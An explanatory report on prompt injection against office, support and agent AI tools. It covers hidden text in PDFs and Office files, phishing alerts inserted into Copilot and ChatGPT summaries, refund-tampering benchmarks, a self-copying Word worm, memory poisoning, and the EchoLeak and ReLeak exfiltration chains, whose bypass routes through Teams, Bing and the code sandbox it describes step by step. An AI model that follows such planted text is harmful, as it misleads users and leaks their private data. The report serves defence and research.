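# Prompt injection in office, customer-service, legal and educational AI tools

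## How can text in someone else's document become an instruction to an AI tool?

Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow instructions that neither its user nor its operator gave. The user is the person who asks the tool for something, and the operator is the company that built or runs it. AI tools now summarise email, answer support tickets, review contracts and grade essays. They run on large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from the text they have received. Much of what these tools read is third-party content, anything that neither the user nor the operator wrote, and a model can treat a sentence in that content as an instruction.

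The programmer Simon Willison named this flaw "prompt injection" on 12 September 2022 in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), which discussed examples that Riley Goodside had posted a day earlier. Goodside had asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate into French a passage that contained a command to write something else. The model followed the command, even when Goodside warned it that the passage might contain tricks. Willison considered this a security flaw because developers were already building products the same way, by joining their own fixed instruction to whatever text a customer supplied. Within days, a recruitment start-up released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work, and strangers got it to post a threat against the president.

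In those cases the person who wrote the planted text was also the person addressing the tool, so these were direct prompt injections. In indirect prompt injection, someone other than the user puts instructions in material the system reads, such as an email or a file. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea and tried it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read whatever page the user had open. Instructions on the page changed the chatbot's behaviour even when the user could not see them. The victim of an indirect injection is the user, such as a recruiter who makes an ordinary request to score a CV in which the applicant has planted a command.

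Willison distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a model to break its maker's safety rules. Some researchers, however, count certain jailbreaks as prompt injection. Willison (2025) observed in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the model's vendor, when it threatens the developers' own customers.

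### From file to answer

When a user types "summarise this file", the tool first has to fetch the file. The user may have attached it, but an assistant connected to a mailbox or a shared drive can also search emails, files or records and add the matches to what the model reads. This step is called retrieval, and it may select a document the user has never opened.

Next, the tool turns the file into text. A Word document is a compressed bundle of markup files and a PDF is largely a list of drawing commands, so a program called an extractor has to recover the words. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) divides the extractor's job into three decisions: which parts of the file to read, whether to apply display rules such as number formats, and how to order text that is laid out in two dimensions. Some tools avoid extraction by converting each page to an image for a model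 to read. Li estimates that this costs roughly a hundred times as much as extraction, which remains the usual method.

The tool then adds the extracted text to the context, which is all the text a language model is given at once. The context typically holds the operator's standing instructions, the earlier conversation, the user's request and the contents of the file, in one continuous sequence from which the model predicts its answer.

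Finally, the tool displays the answer or passes it to other software. Even displaying the answer can have effects, because the program may also load an image from an address in it. An agent, an AI system that can act through software, uses the model's output to send an email or change a record.

No step in this sequence reliably records who wrote which words. The tool may record who sent a file, but the extractor passes on the text without identifying the author of each part. Developers label parts of the context as coming from the operator, the user or a tool, but these labels identify the channel through which text arrived, not its author. A whole contract therefore gets the same label, including a clause added by the other side's lawyer.

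Labelling text as user input or tool output does not settle which role a model assigns to it. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained small classifiers to estimate that role from a model's internal activity. They used identical passages wrapped in different labels, so that only the label could make a difference. They then relabelled the users' words in 200 real conversations as tool output. In four open models, the classifiers still gave those words a 76 to 88% probability of being user text and no more than 20% of being tool output. The role these models assigned to the text depended largely on its style.

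Models were also more likely to follow a planted command when they registered it more strongly as user text. Ye and colleagues measured this in 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the system follows the planted command, was 2% in the group of attempts where the model registered the command most weakly as user text and 70% in the group where it did so most strongly. Models do resist some attacks. In a simpler test, most of them followed an ordinary fake request in a web page in 0 to 2% of attempts. The researchers attribute this resistance to familiarity with known attacks rather than an understanding of where the text came from, which would leave new phrasings dangerous. They examined the internal activity of mid-sized models only, so it is unclear how strong the effect is in the largest commercial systems.

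### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an old flaw in websites. SQL is a language for querying databases. A careless program pastes the name a visitor types into a line of SQL. If the visitor types SQL commands instead, the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a gap for the name and sends the name separately. The database then treats whatever the visitor typed as a value.

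In 2022 Willison hoped for a model with separate inputs for instructions and data. A reader pointed out that a version of GPT-3 already had both, and commands planted in the data input still worked. Four days after coining the term "prompt injection", Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he thought separating the inputs was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the current architecture of language models.

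A database executes commands and stores values as separate operations, so a programmer can force it to treat a piece of text as a value and never as a command. A language model has only one operation, which is to predict the next token, a small piece of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C wrote that under the hood there is "only ever 'next token'". Putting instructions and documents in separate boxes on a developer's screen does not help if their contents end up in the same sequence of tokens.

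Developers can still train a model to favour its operator's instructions, mark the passages that are data, or run an injection classifier, a separate model or filter that tries to detect planted instructions before the main model acts on them. David C sees all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an outsider can trick into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a fooled system can do. He forecasts, but does not prove, that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in current designs. Chu (2026) reaches a related diagnosis in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based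 AI Agents*, which reviews 116 papers and attributes every surveyed attack on the tools that agents use to misplaced trust. Chu did the classification alone, so it is weak corroboration.

### The page a person sees and the text a program extracts

A user who checks a file before giving it to an AI tool can miss hidden text, which software extracts from the file but a person looking at the page does not see. The simplest kinds are white letters on a white background and type too small to notice. Text can also sit in a document's metadata, comments, undisplayed form fields, image descriptions for screen readers, or a presentation's speaker notes. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark for hidden prompts, gives the example of comments in HTML, the markup behind web pages and much email. These comments don't appear on the displayed page but remain in the raw text that goes to the model.

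The design of some file formats lets a document show a person one text and give an AI tool another. A PDF, for example, stores the shapes drawn on the page separately from the data about which characters they represent. Search, copying and accessibility tools rely on the character data, but the PDF standard never required it to match the visible page. Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, identified 25 ways the two can differ and tested them on seven commercial AI services. Each service repeated the planted, unseen answer at least once in ten calls for between 12 and 21 of the 25 mismatches. No service gave that answer in 1,260 control runs with the same visible content and no mismatch.

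Liu and Ming planted false claims and altered answers in these files, not commands. Their figures therefore measure whether unseen text reaches the answer, but don't show how often a model would obey a command hidden the same way. They also found that exposure depended more on the software that prepares the file than on the model behind it. A model with the same name could receive different text through a web chat than through a developer's interface. One web product appeared safe with short PDFs because no unseen text came through, but unseen text came through again with longer ones.

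Office files have the same weakness in more places. Li ran ten widely used extractors on Word, Excel and PowerPoint files and found 19 places where at least one extracted text that a person would not see in the normal view. In 12 other places, at least one dropped text that a person would see, such as a footer with a safety limit. Ordinary files also contain unseen text. In a sample of 2,229 real documents, 7% of the Word files contained hidden text, 6% of the spreadsheets had a hidden sheet and 71% of the presentations had speaker notes, so a company that blocked every file with unseen text would block most of its presentations.

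Hidden text can mislead without giving an instruction. In October 2026, Li gave four chat assistants a compliance report with a false claim in hidden text and asked them to "Summarize this file". Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot passed the claim on without comment in all ten trials; ChatGPT never did. Li classes this as misinformation rather than prompt injection because the model does what the user asked.

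An instruction can also sit in plain view. Business documents are full of instructions, such as "reply by Friday", "quote this reference" or "send the form to accounts". A planted instruction can look just like these, and a reader will take it for a note to a colleague or sales talk. Removing hidden text won't catch it, and a list of forbidden phrases helps little because, as David C notes, there are endless ways to word the same request.

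### A supplier's quotation

In an invented example, a buyer at a small manufacturer asks an AI assistant to compare three quotations for a packing machine and recommend one. The quotations are for £41,000, £44,000 and £52,000, and the highest is from Supplier C. Supplier C has added a sentence in white text below its price table to ask any automated reader to rank its offer first.

The assistant fetches the three PDFs from the buyer's mailbox. The extractor keeps the words of the white sentence but discards the colour, so the sentence appears as ordinary text between the prices and the delivery terms. The tool places all three texts in the context alongside the buyer's request, perhaps with a label that marks them as attachments. The context then contains two requests about ranking, one from the buyer and one from Supplier C. The model may ignore Supplier C's request or warn the buyer about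 it. If it follows the planted request, it recommends Supplier C and supports the recommendation with real features of the quotation, such as a longer warranty. The buyer sees Supplier C at the top of the comparison, opens the PDF to check, and finds the warranty as described.

Everything in that comparison could be true, and the assistant has used only permissions it already had. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar case. An outside provider controlled only the text attached to its own offer, GPT-5 served as the assistant, and six language models simulated users choosing among three candidates. Compared with neutral text, the planted text raised the rate at which simulated users chose the provider's offer by an average of 77, 47 and 34 percentage points in three test environments. The offer was weaker than its rivals on quality and cost in a third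 of the tasks, but it always met the user's core requirements, so the experiment concerns steering among plausible options. Simulated users may also be easier to persuade than a buyer who has to justify the spending.

### Three kinds of harm

Supplier C's sentence corrupts an output, so the user gets a wrong, slanted or incomplete answer. Injected text can also leak data or cause an unwanted action. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated early versions of all three in 2023. They made Bing Chat give false summaries of search results and coax a user into revealing a name that the attacker could then collect. In a mock email program built on GPT-4, a planted message caused the model to forward that message to people in the user's address book. The program used prepared content rather than a real mailbox, so this last demonstration showed that the model would comply but did not test a commercial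 product's safeguards.

The tool's access determines which of these harms are possible. A corrupted answer requires only that the model read the planted text. An unwanted action requires an agent that can act. If the buyer's assistant could place orders, Supplier C's sentence might lead to a purchase. Leaking data, or exfiltration, means moving private data to a place an attacker can read. Willison described three conditions that together allow this, which he named the lethal trifecta: the tool has access to private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can send data out.

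A tool that can load an image or show the user a link can send data out in the web address. Office assistants often meet the other two conditions by design, since they search private mail and anyone can send an email. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, recognised the trifecta in a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. "Zero-click" means that the victim doesn't have to click anything, open a message or give approval, though the assistant must still process the planted text.

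The buyer's assistant has access to the rival quotations, which are private, and reads Supplier C's text, which is untrusted. If it can also send email without approval, a different hidden sentence could make it forward the rivals' prices to Supplier C. Willison reports that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route by which data could leave. That fix protects the prices but leaves the planted sentence in the context, where it can still make the assistant rank Supplier C first.

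## How can injected text mislead a user or disrupt work without stealing anything?

An attacker who cannot get data out of an AI tool may still be able to change what it writes. Microsoft has recorded such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, affecting Outlook for iOS. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42893* (2026), titled with the flaw's public reference number, reproduces Microsoft's severity rating of 7.5 out of 10 on the CVSS scale. The rating lists no effect on confidentiality and a high effect on integrity, meaning an attacker could tamper with information without reading any. The attack required no account and no action by the victim. Microsoft has issued a fix and lists the flaw as not exploited.

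### False summaries and missing warnings

Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, showed that hidden instructions in emails from outside an organisation could make Copilot in Outlook misreport facts. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, he could change appointment times in a daily summary. He also planted a fake result from a software tool that led Copilot to report that the organisation was under cyberattack. An employee who relied on these summaries could miss a meeting or raise a false alarm with the security team.

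The design fault was that Copilot received text from outside senders without enough separation from the user's own request. Microsoft's fix isolates that text before Copilot processes it. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-55145 Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability* explains that the fix requires administrators to switch on external sender tagging, which marks mail from outside the organisation. Microsoft rated the flaw 6.3 and knew of no attacks that used it. Although Microsoft classed the flaw as tampering, it rated the effect on confidentiality as high and the effect on integrity as low, probably because the same flaw could put internal material into replies to an attacker. A severity score can therefore be a poor measure of how badly a false summary might mislead someone.

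Planted text can also make a summary leave something out. Suppose Supplier C, in the earlier example of three quotations, charges extra for installation and includes text in its quotation telling AI tools not to mention the charge. The buyer's comparison could omit the charge even if everything else in it is accurate. To notice the omission, the buyer would have to read the quotation, which is the work the assistant was meant to save.

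Microsoft (2026) gives a similar scenario in a report on attempts to bias AI assistants. A parent asks whether an online game is safe for a child, and an assistant primed to trust the game's publisher does not mention the game's unmoderated chat. Microsoft invented the scenario as an illustration and did not test how readily an assistant would make such an omission.

### A phishing message in the assistant's own voice

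A phishing message poses as one from a trusted sender to make someone click a link or give up a password. *Co-Pilot, Disengage Autophish*, from the security company Permiso, shows how to deliver such a message through an email summary. The attacker adds instructions for Copilot to a routine business email, in text that the recipient is unlikely to notice. When the recipient asks for a summary, Copilot summarises the email correctly, then adds a security alert about a sign-in from an unknown device, with a link to click. The alert appears in Copilot's panel and looks like a notice from Microsoft.

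Permiso tried this in three places where employees can ask for a summary: a button in Outlook, the Copilot chat beside the message, and Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program. Copilot in Teams followed the hidden instructions most readily. The chat in Outlook was usually more resistant, though in some email programs it also followed them. A user who knows all three as "Copilot" has no reason to expect different levels of protection.

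Permiso reported the flaw on 23 January 2026. Microsoft traced part of it to how some programs displayed text and handled links, and finished rolling out a fix on 11 March. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950* (2026) lists the flaw, CVE-2026-26133, with a severity of 7.1.

Gemini for Workspace, the assistant in Google's office programs, had the same weakness. Permiso cites an earlier demonstration, from 2025, in which the AI security group 0DIN hid instructions in an email. The instructions made Gemini add a phishing warning to its summary, and the warning seemed to come from the system itself.

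Permiso's *ChatGPhish* (May 2026) moves the attack from emails to web pages and describes it as the same transfer of trust in a different product. When a user asks ChatGPT to summarise a page, content planted in the page appears in the answer. The display was partly at fault. CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026) explains that the ChatGPT website trusted links and image addresses from the page and showed them as live, clickable parts of the answer. CloudEagle adds that the news site The Register reproduced the behaviour on the day Permiso published it. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) points out that the attacker only uses ChatGPT's interface and doesn't break into ChatGPT. Showing links from a summarised page as plain text, or labelling them with the name of the page, would make them much harder to mistake for ChatGPT's own.

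These attacks depend on people trusting a summary more than the message behind it, and Permiso argues that they do. Employees have been trained for years to distrust emails, so a strange notice at the foot of one puts them on guard. They have had no such training for the assistant's panel, which their employer may have endorsed and which shows the same notice neatly formatted with one obvious button. A summary can also leave out the clues people use to judge an email, such as an odd sender address or clumsy phrasing.

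This explanation is plausible, but Permiso did not test it on users. The simulated users in the experiment by Wang and colleagues were choosing among offers, so we can't infer from their behaviour how many employees would click a false alert.

### Refusing to process a file

A defence can itself disrupt work. In Permiso's simplest test, Copilot detected the planted instructions and refused to summarise the email. That protected the user from a false alert, but the sender's text had still prevented the user from getting a summary.

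Permiso planted the text to change the summary, so the refusal was a side effect. But someone could cause a refusal on purpose by adding an obviously suspicious sentence to a document they don't want summarised. An employee who gets no summary can open the email. Refusals would be more disruptive in an office that processes thousands of invoices automatically, because a person would have to handle each refused file. The software can avoid refusing by removing the suspicious passage and processing the rest, but this works only as well as it can tell the two apart.

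### Changed drafts and task tampering

Injected text can make an assistant that writes documents put errors into the user's own work. Måløy demonstrated this in Microsoft Word with hidden text in a source document. When a user asked Copilot to draft a report from that document, Copilot halved the financial figures. Copilot's behaviour would not have looked unusual, because the user had asked for a report and got one.

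In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) call it task tampering when planted text changes how a system does the user's task without replacing it. They built a benchmark to measure this because most earlier tests used planted commands that told an agent to do something unrelated.

In one case, a buyer on an online marketplace claims that an item arrived damaged, and the user asks an agent to settle the dispute and take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The authorised refund in the record is $899.99, but the buyer's evidence contains text meant to raise it to $1,074.99. The agent reads the evidence, consults the record and issues a refund whether or not the attack works, so a successful attack changes only the amount.

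The benchmark has 90 such cases, divided among office work, software projects and marketplace disputes. The attacker is always a legitimate participant, such as a supplier or a buyer, who controls only their own material and does not know exactly what the user will ask. For each case, the researchers kept the task and the harmful result the same and varied the justification in the planted text. The text could misstate the goal, the rule for deciding, the consequences of a choice, the available options, the meaning of a figure or the current facts. This produced 1,343 attacks with one kind of justification each and 90 that combined several. Two people independently checked each case before the researchers accepted it.

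Zhang and colleagues ran the attacks on five models: DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With no added defence, the average attack success rate was 17.0%, ranging from 11.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek V3.1. The attacks also reduced the share of users' tasks that the agents completed, from 95.3% without planted text to 83.7% with it.

The table gives the average success rate for each kind of justification, without a defence and with an injection classifier that removes the text it detects.

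| What the planted text misstates | In the refund case | No defence | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | A request for the larger refund | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | An invented policy that adds repair costs | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | A warning of trouble if the refund is smaller | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available options | A claim that the system can't pay less | 19.0% | 3.9% |
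| The meaning of a figure | A claim that the recorded price excludes repairs | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| The current facts | A false statement of the authorised amount | 18.6% | 12.1% |

A direct request for the larger refund resembles the planted commands in earlier benchmarks, and the classifier stopped most such attacks. It did much worse against false statements of fact, which look like the ordinary contents of a business document. When the researchers examined two of the models more closely, they found that the classifier had completely removed 78 to 85% of the attacks on the goal, but only 26 to 34% of those that misstated a fact or the meaning of a figure. It removed some legitimate material in only 1 to 5% of runs.

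The models themselves also gave less warning of false facts. When an agent explicitly resisted the planted text, the researchers checked whether it also identified the text as manipulation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 69% of such runs where the text attacked the goal, and GLM-5 in 38%. Both models did so least often when the text misstated a fact or the meaning of a figure. In many other runs the agent neither followed the planted text nor mentioned it, so the user gets a correct result but never learns that the other party tried to cheat.

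Checks on an agent's actions helped little, because the agent was supposed to issue a refund. Progent, a defence that restricts which tools an agent can use and how, left the attacks' average success rate at 15.4%. A person who approves the agent's actions may also miss the attack. An unexpected email to a stranger stands out, but a refund of $1,074.99 looks normal unless the approver remembers or looks up the right amount. The study did not include human approvers, so this is an inference from how the attacks work.

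CaMeL, a stricter defence, tracks where each value comes from and accepts important ones, such as an amount or a recipient, only from trusted fields. It cut the attack success rate to 1.3%, but agents using it completed only 13.3% of ordinary tasks.

The rates do not estimate how often such attacks would succeed in a real office. The researchers chose tasks in which the agent was certain to encounter the planted text and face the decision it targeted, which a real attacker could not count on. All five models now have successors. In every case, the user also stated which record should settle the matter. Real users often leave that out, which could make tampering harder for a model to recognise.

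The benchmark also stretches the usual meaning of prompt injection, since a false statement of the authorised refund is not an instruction. Zhang and colleagues define an attack by whether the writer has authority over what the text tries to decide. Buyers are entitled to give a reason for wanting a refund, so a lie about the reason is misinformation, but planted text that tries to set the amount is prompt injection because they have no authority over it. This definition covers both commands and false claims that cause the same loss. However, applying it requires someone to decide who has authority over what, which most documents don't specify.

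### Text that copies itself into the next document

Måløy's hidden text in Word also made Copilot copy that text into the new report, so the report could corrupt whatever someone later drafted from it. Software that copies itself from one system to the next is known as a worm, and Måløy calls his demonstration one of the first public examples of an AI worm moving through ordinary office documents. Willison (2026) wrote that hidden white text was familiar, but that this was the first example he had seen that was designed to copy itself.

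The hidden text spreads when a victim receives a document containing it and uses that document as a source for a new report, or when Copilot retrieves the document from the victim's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage. Copilot follows the hidden instructions and writes a report with altered figures and a copy of the hidden text. If a colleague then asks Copilot to draft something from that report, the process repeats, even if the original document has been deleted.

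This worm spreads much more slowly than one that spreads by itself. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* notes that each new copy needs another person to draft or edit with Copilot while an infected file is in the context. Smith's *Copilot Word AI Worm Can Spread Hidden Prompts Between Documents* adds that the test did not show a document infecting a computer merely because someone received or previewed it. Måløy built the worm as a demonstration, and these accounts describe no company that has lost work to it.

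In 2024, researchers from Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and the software company Intuit built a worm using a prompt that makes a model repeat the prompt in its output. IBM's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems* reports that they tested it on ChatGPT, Gemini and an open model called LLaVA, and that it could extract personal data from email. Email suits such a worm because every message has a recipient. An assistant reads an infected message while drafting a reply, the reply carries a copy of the planted text, and the recipient's assistant then reads that copy. If the assistants send replies automatically, the text can spread without any human action. If a person approves each draft, the text stops spreading when someone notices it, which is less likely if it is hidden.

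Måløy reported the Word flaw to Microsoft on 6 March 2026 and published it 144 days later. In April Microsoft released a new editing feature that stopped his original prompt, and in July it moved Copilot for Word to a newer model. After each change, he got the attack working again by rewording the prompt. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* reports that Microsoft then said it had addressed his findings, but that attacks of this type still worked on the day he published. Both can be true if Microsoft blocked the specific prompts he had reported without fixing the underlying weakness.

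Måløy doubts that any filter can close this gap, because a model has to read a text to judge whether it is hostile, and the text can influence that judgement. A separate model that checks the text first would face the same problem, and he thinks it would need to be about as capable as the model it protects. However, Zhang and colleagues' classifier used the same model as the agent and still cut the average attack success rate from 17.0% to 6.6%. Such a filter can therefore prevent many attacks, though it can't guarantee that a given document is safe. Måløy advises Microsoft's customers to treat every document from outside as untrusted, to check source documents before drafting from them, and to review whatever Copilot has edited before sending it on.

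### Instructions saved to the assistant's memory

In the cases so far, the planted text does harm only when it is in the context. Many assistants also have a memory, which saves facts and preferences, such as a user's current project or liking for formal replies, and adds them to the context in later conversations. If planted text gets an instruction into this memory, the instruction can affect answers weeks later, on subjects unrelated to the page or email it came from.

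Businesses have already tried to use injected text for advertising, a practice Microsoft calls "AI recommendation poisoning". A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website, and the button opens the visitor's own assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary of the page, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Because the text arrives in the box where the user normally types, there is little to show the assistant that someone else wrote it.

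Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over a 60-day period and found about 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one sold security products. All were real businesses with no sign of being criminal fronts. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that website owners can install, whose makers advertise them as a way to get more mentions in AI answers.

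This is evidence of real attempts, but not of how much they achieved. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked the buttons, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether anyone bought something as a result. It found that the effect differed between assistants and changed over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Its most alarming example is an invented story about a finance director who commits millions to a cloud supplier because of a biased recommendation.

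A web page can also write to an assistant's memory without any special button. In June 2026 Måløy disclosed that a malicious page could make Copilot save an unwanted memory when a user asked for a summary. The memory then persisted across the user's web and work sessions until someone deleted it. Microsoft fixed this for all customers, who did not have to do anything.

In August 2026, the security company Varonis disclosed a similar flaw, one of three that it collectively named CoSnitch. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, a web page could place an attacker's instructions in Copilot's permanent memory when Copilot summarised the page. Notebookcheck reports that the summary looked ordinary to the user. The other two flaws allowed an attacker to take data, which helps to explain why Microsoft gave the whole set a high severity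 score of 8.8. Varonis had reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed them on its own servers in mid-August. Varonis found no evidence that anyone had used them in an attack.

The usual response to a compromised account does not remove a poisoned memory. Varonis found that the planted instructions survived changing the password, signing out of all sessions and re-enrolling the user's device, because none of these steps changes what the assistant has stored. Microsoft recommends that users review their saved memories in the assistant's settings and delete any they don't recognise. It also advises companies to search their email and chat for links that open an AI assistant with a request to remember something, since those links show which employees may have an entry to delete.

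## How can one email make an office assistant leak company data?

An email from a stranger can make an office assistant leak company data if the assistant reads the email alongside private material, follows the instructions in it, and puts some of that material into something that leaves the company. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found such a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak. Aim published the details on 11 June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Its public reference is CVE-2025-32711, and BeyondMachines' *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot AI called EchoLeak enabled data exfiltration* lists its severity as 9.3 out of 10.

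Several earlier attacks on Copilot worked only if the attacker already had access to someone's email account. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, presented them in August 2024 (Fortune, 2024). For EchoLeak, the attacker only had to send the victim an email, from any address.

### The email waits for a question

In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, written for Aim Labs, Ravia (2025) describes the attack stage by stage. Only a company's employees can question Copilot directly, but to answer them it searches the employee's mailbox, OneDrive files and Teams chats, and the company's internal SharePoint sites. Anyone who knows an employee's email address can add text to that mailbox by sending an email.

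Microsoft's injection classifier missed this email because Aim Labs had written the instructions as if they were meant for the employee who received it. The design flaw was relying on wording to identify an attack. Ravia adds that developers need good collections of real injections to train a classifier, and that these are scarce.

An email that gets past the classifier has no effect until Copilot retrieves it. Many retrieval systems convert each passage of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then pick the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the user's question. Microsoft does not publish the details of Copilot's system, but if it works this way, an email about one subject would be retrieved only when the employee asked about that subject. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long email that covered many routine office matters, and Copilot retrieved it in response to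 questions on various topics. The design fault at this stage was that Copilot could select a stranger's email for the same context as internal documents.

EchoLeak was a zero-click flaw, but the employee did have to use Copilot. In *EchoLeak*, an academic case study of the flaw, Reddy and Gujral (2025) assume that the victim at least occasionally asks Copilot to summarise recent emails or find information about a project. Almost anyone who has the assistant would do this, so the requirement offers little protection.

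### The answer carries the data out

Suppose a personnel manager has been using Copilot to revise a list of planned redundancies. In the same chat, she asks how many days of leave employees can carry over to next year. Copilot retrieves the company's leave policy and also the stranger's email, which has a passage about leave. The context now contains both the redundancy list and the stranger's instructions. If the model follows those instructions, it searches the context for sensitive information, finds the list, and adds names from it to a web address in its answer.

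Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He considers it the central fault in the attack. It is a case of the "confused deputy" problem that David C described, because Copilot uses the manager's permissions on the stranger's behalf. Ravia wants a separate name for it to help engineers build a specific defence. Such a defence could check whether text from outside the company was causing the model to use data from inside, without having to decide whether an email sounds malicious.

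According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the whole conversation so far, the files and messages Copilot had retrieved, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the company. The attacker couldn't know what the context would contain, because it depended on what the employee had been doing.

Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot could not send email on its own, so the attack used the answer on the manager's screen to get the data out. A web address can include extra text after the name of the site, and the site's server records the whole address when someone visits. A link to the attacker's site could therefore carry the redundancy list in its address and deliver it if the manager clicked. To prevent this, Microsoft had made Copilot remove links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter did not recognise every way of writing a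 link.

The filter had the same gap for images, so the user did not have to click anything. A browser loads an image as soon as it displays the page, and if the image's address contains private text, loading the image sends that text to the server.

The last safeguard was the content security policy on Copilot's web page, a list of sites from which the browser may load material. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, so the browser wouldn't contact it. But the list included Microsoft services that would fetch other web addresses on request. Aim Labs first found one in SharePoint, which worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. It then found one in Teams that required nothing from the employee. The browser requested the image through Teams, which forwarded the request to the attacker's server, and the server recorded the address with the private text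 in it. The design fault was to trust these services because they belonged to Microsoft, even though they would forward a request to any server.

The manager would have had little reason to suspect a leak. Copilot normally cites its sources, but the planted text could make it leave the stranger's email out of the citations. Reddy and Gujral write that the result would look to her like a broken link or image.

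### How new EchoLeak was, and how Microsoft fixed it

Ravia describes EchoLeak as the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application. Willison calls it an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already found in a dozen products, where a model puts private data into the address of a link. Both descriptions fit. Ravia explains that in the earlier attacks, the user had to direct the chatbot to the malicious material, or the attacker could take only certain data. EchoLeak had neither limit and required no click.

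Reddy and Gujral go further and call EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to take data from an AI system in commercial use. "Weaponising" overstates it, since they also report no evidence that anyone used the flaw outside research. Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral, who are at George Washington University, did not discover the flaw and base their technical account on Aim Labs' report, so their paper doesn't independently confirm that the attack worked. Microsoft issued a CVE and a fix, which is better evidence that it did.

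Ravia knew of no setting a company could have used to prevent the attack before Microsoft fixed it. Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April 2025 and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. Stripping links defeats one technique. Excluding outside messages keeps the stranger's text out of Copilot's context altogether, but Copilot may then miss a customer's email that the employee needs.

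### ReLeak's three exits

*ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, describes three new zero-click attack chains that use an email to take data from Copilot. It comes from the team that found EchoLeak. That team now works as Cato AI Labs because the network company Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025.

All three attack chains begin as EchoLeak did, with an email that Copilot processes during an ordinary request, but they differ in how they send the data out. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the researchers used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts, and that Microsoft's defences against prompt injection failed to stop the attacks.

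The first way out for the data is an image address, as in EchoLeak, but the request goes through a different Microsoft service, the search engine Bing. Copilot put confidential text into the address of an image in its answer. When the browser loaded the image, Bing fetched that address and so delivered the text to the attacker's server. This flaw is CVE-2026-124115.

The second way for data to leak is through a file that Copilot creates (CVE-2026-124132). Copilot put a link containing private data into a new document. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Copilot saved the document to OneDrive or SharePoint, where Microsoft's background processes followed the link. The researchers got this to work with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Nobody had to open the document, and the data could leak even after the employee had closed the chat. A safeguard that only checks the answer on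 the screen would miss this. The design fault is that Microsoft's software automatically followed links in a file whose contents a stranger had influenced.

The third exit is Copilot's code interpreter, which lets the model write and run short programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. The programs run in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from everything else. According to Microsoft's documentation, as reported by Punto Informatico, the sandbox blocks outgoing network traffic, but the researchers found ways to make a program in it send confidential data straight to an outside server. Microsoft rated the severity of this flaw, CVE-2026-78501, at 8.6.

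Each of the three ways to leak data worked on its own. An attacker could in principle combine them so that one would still work if another failed, but the researchers did not demonstrate all three together.

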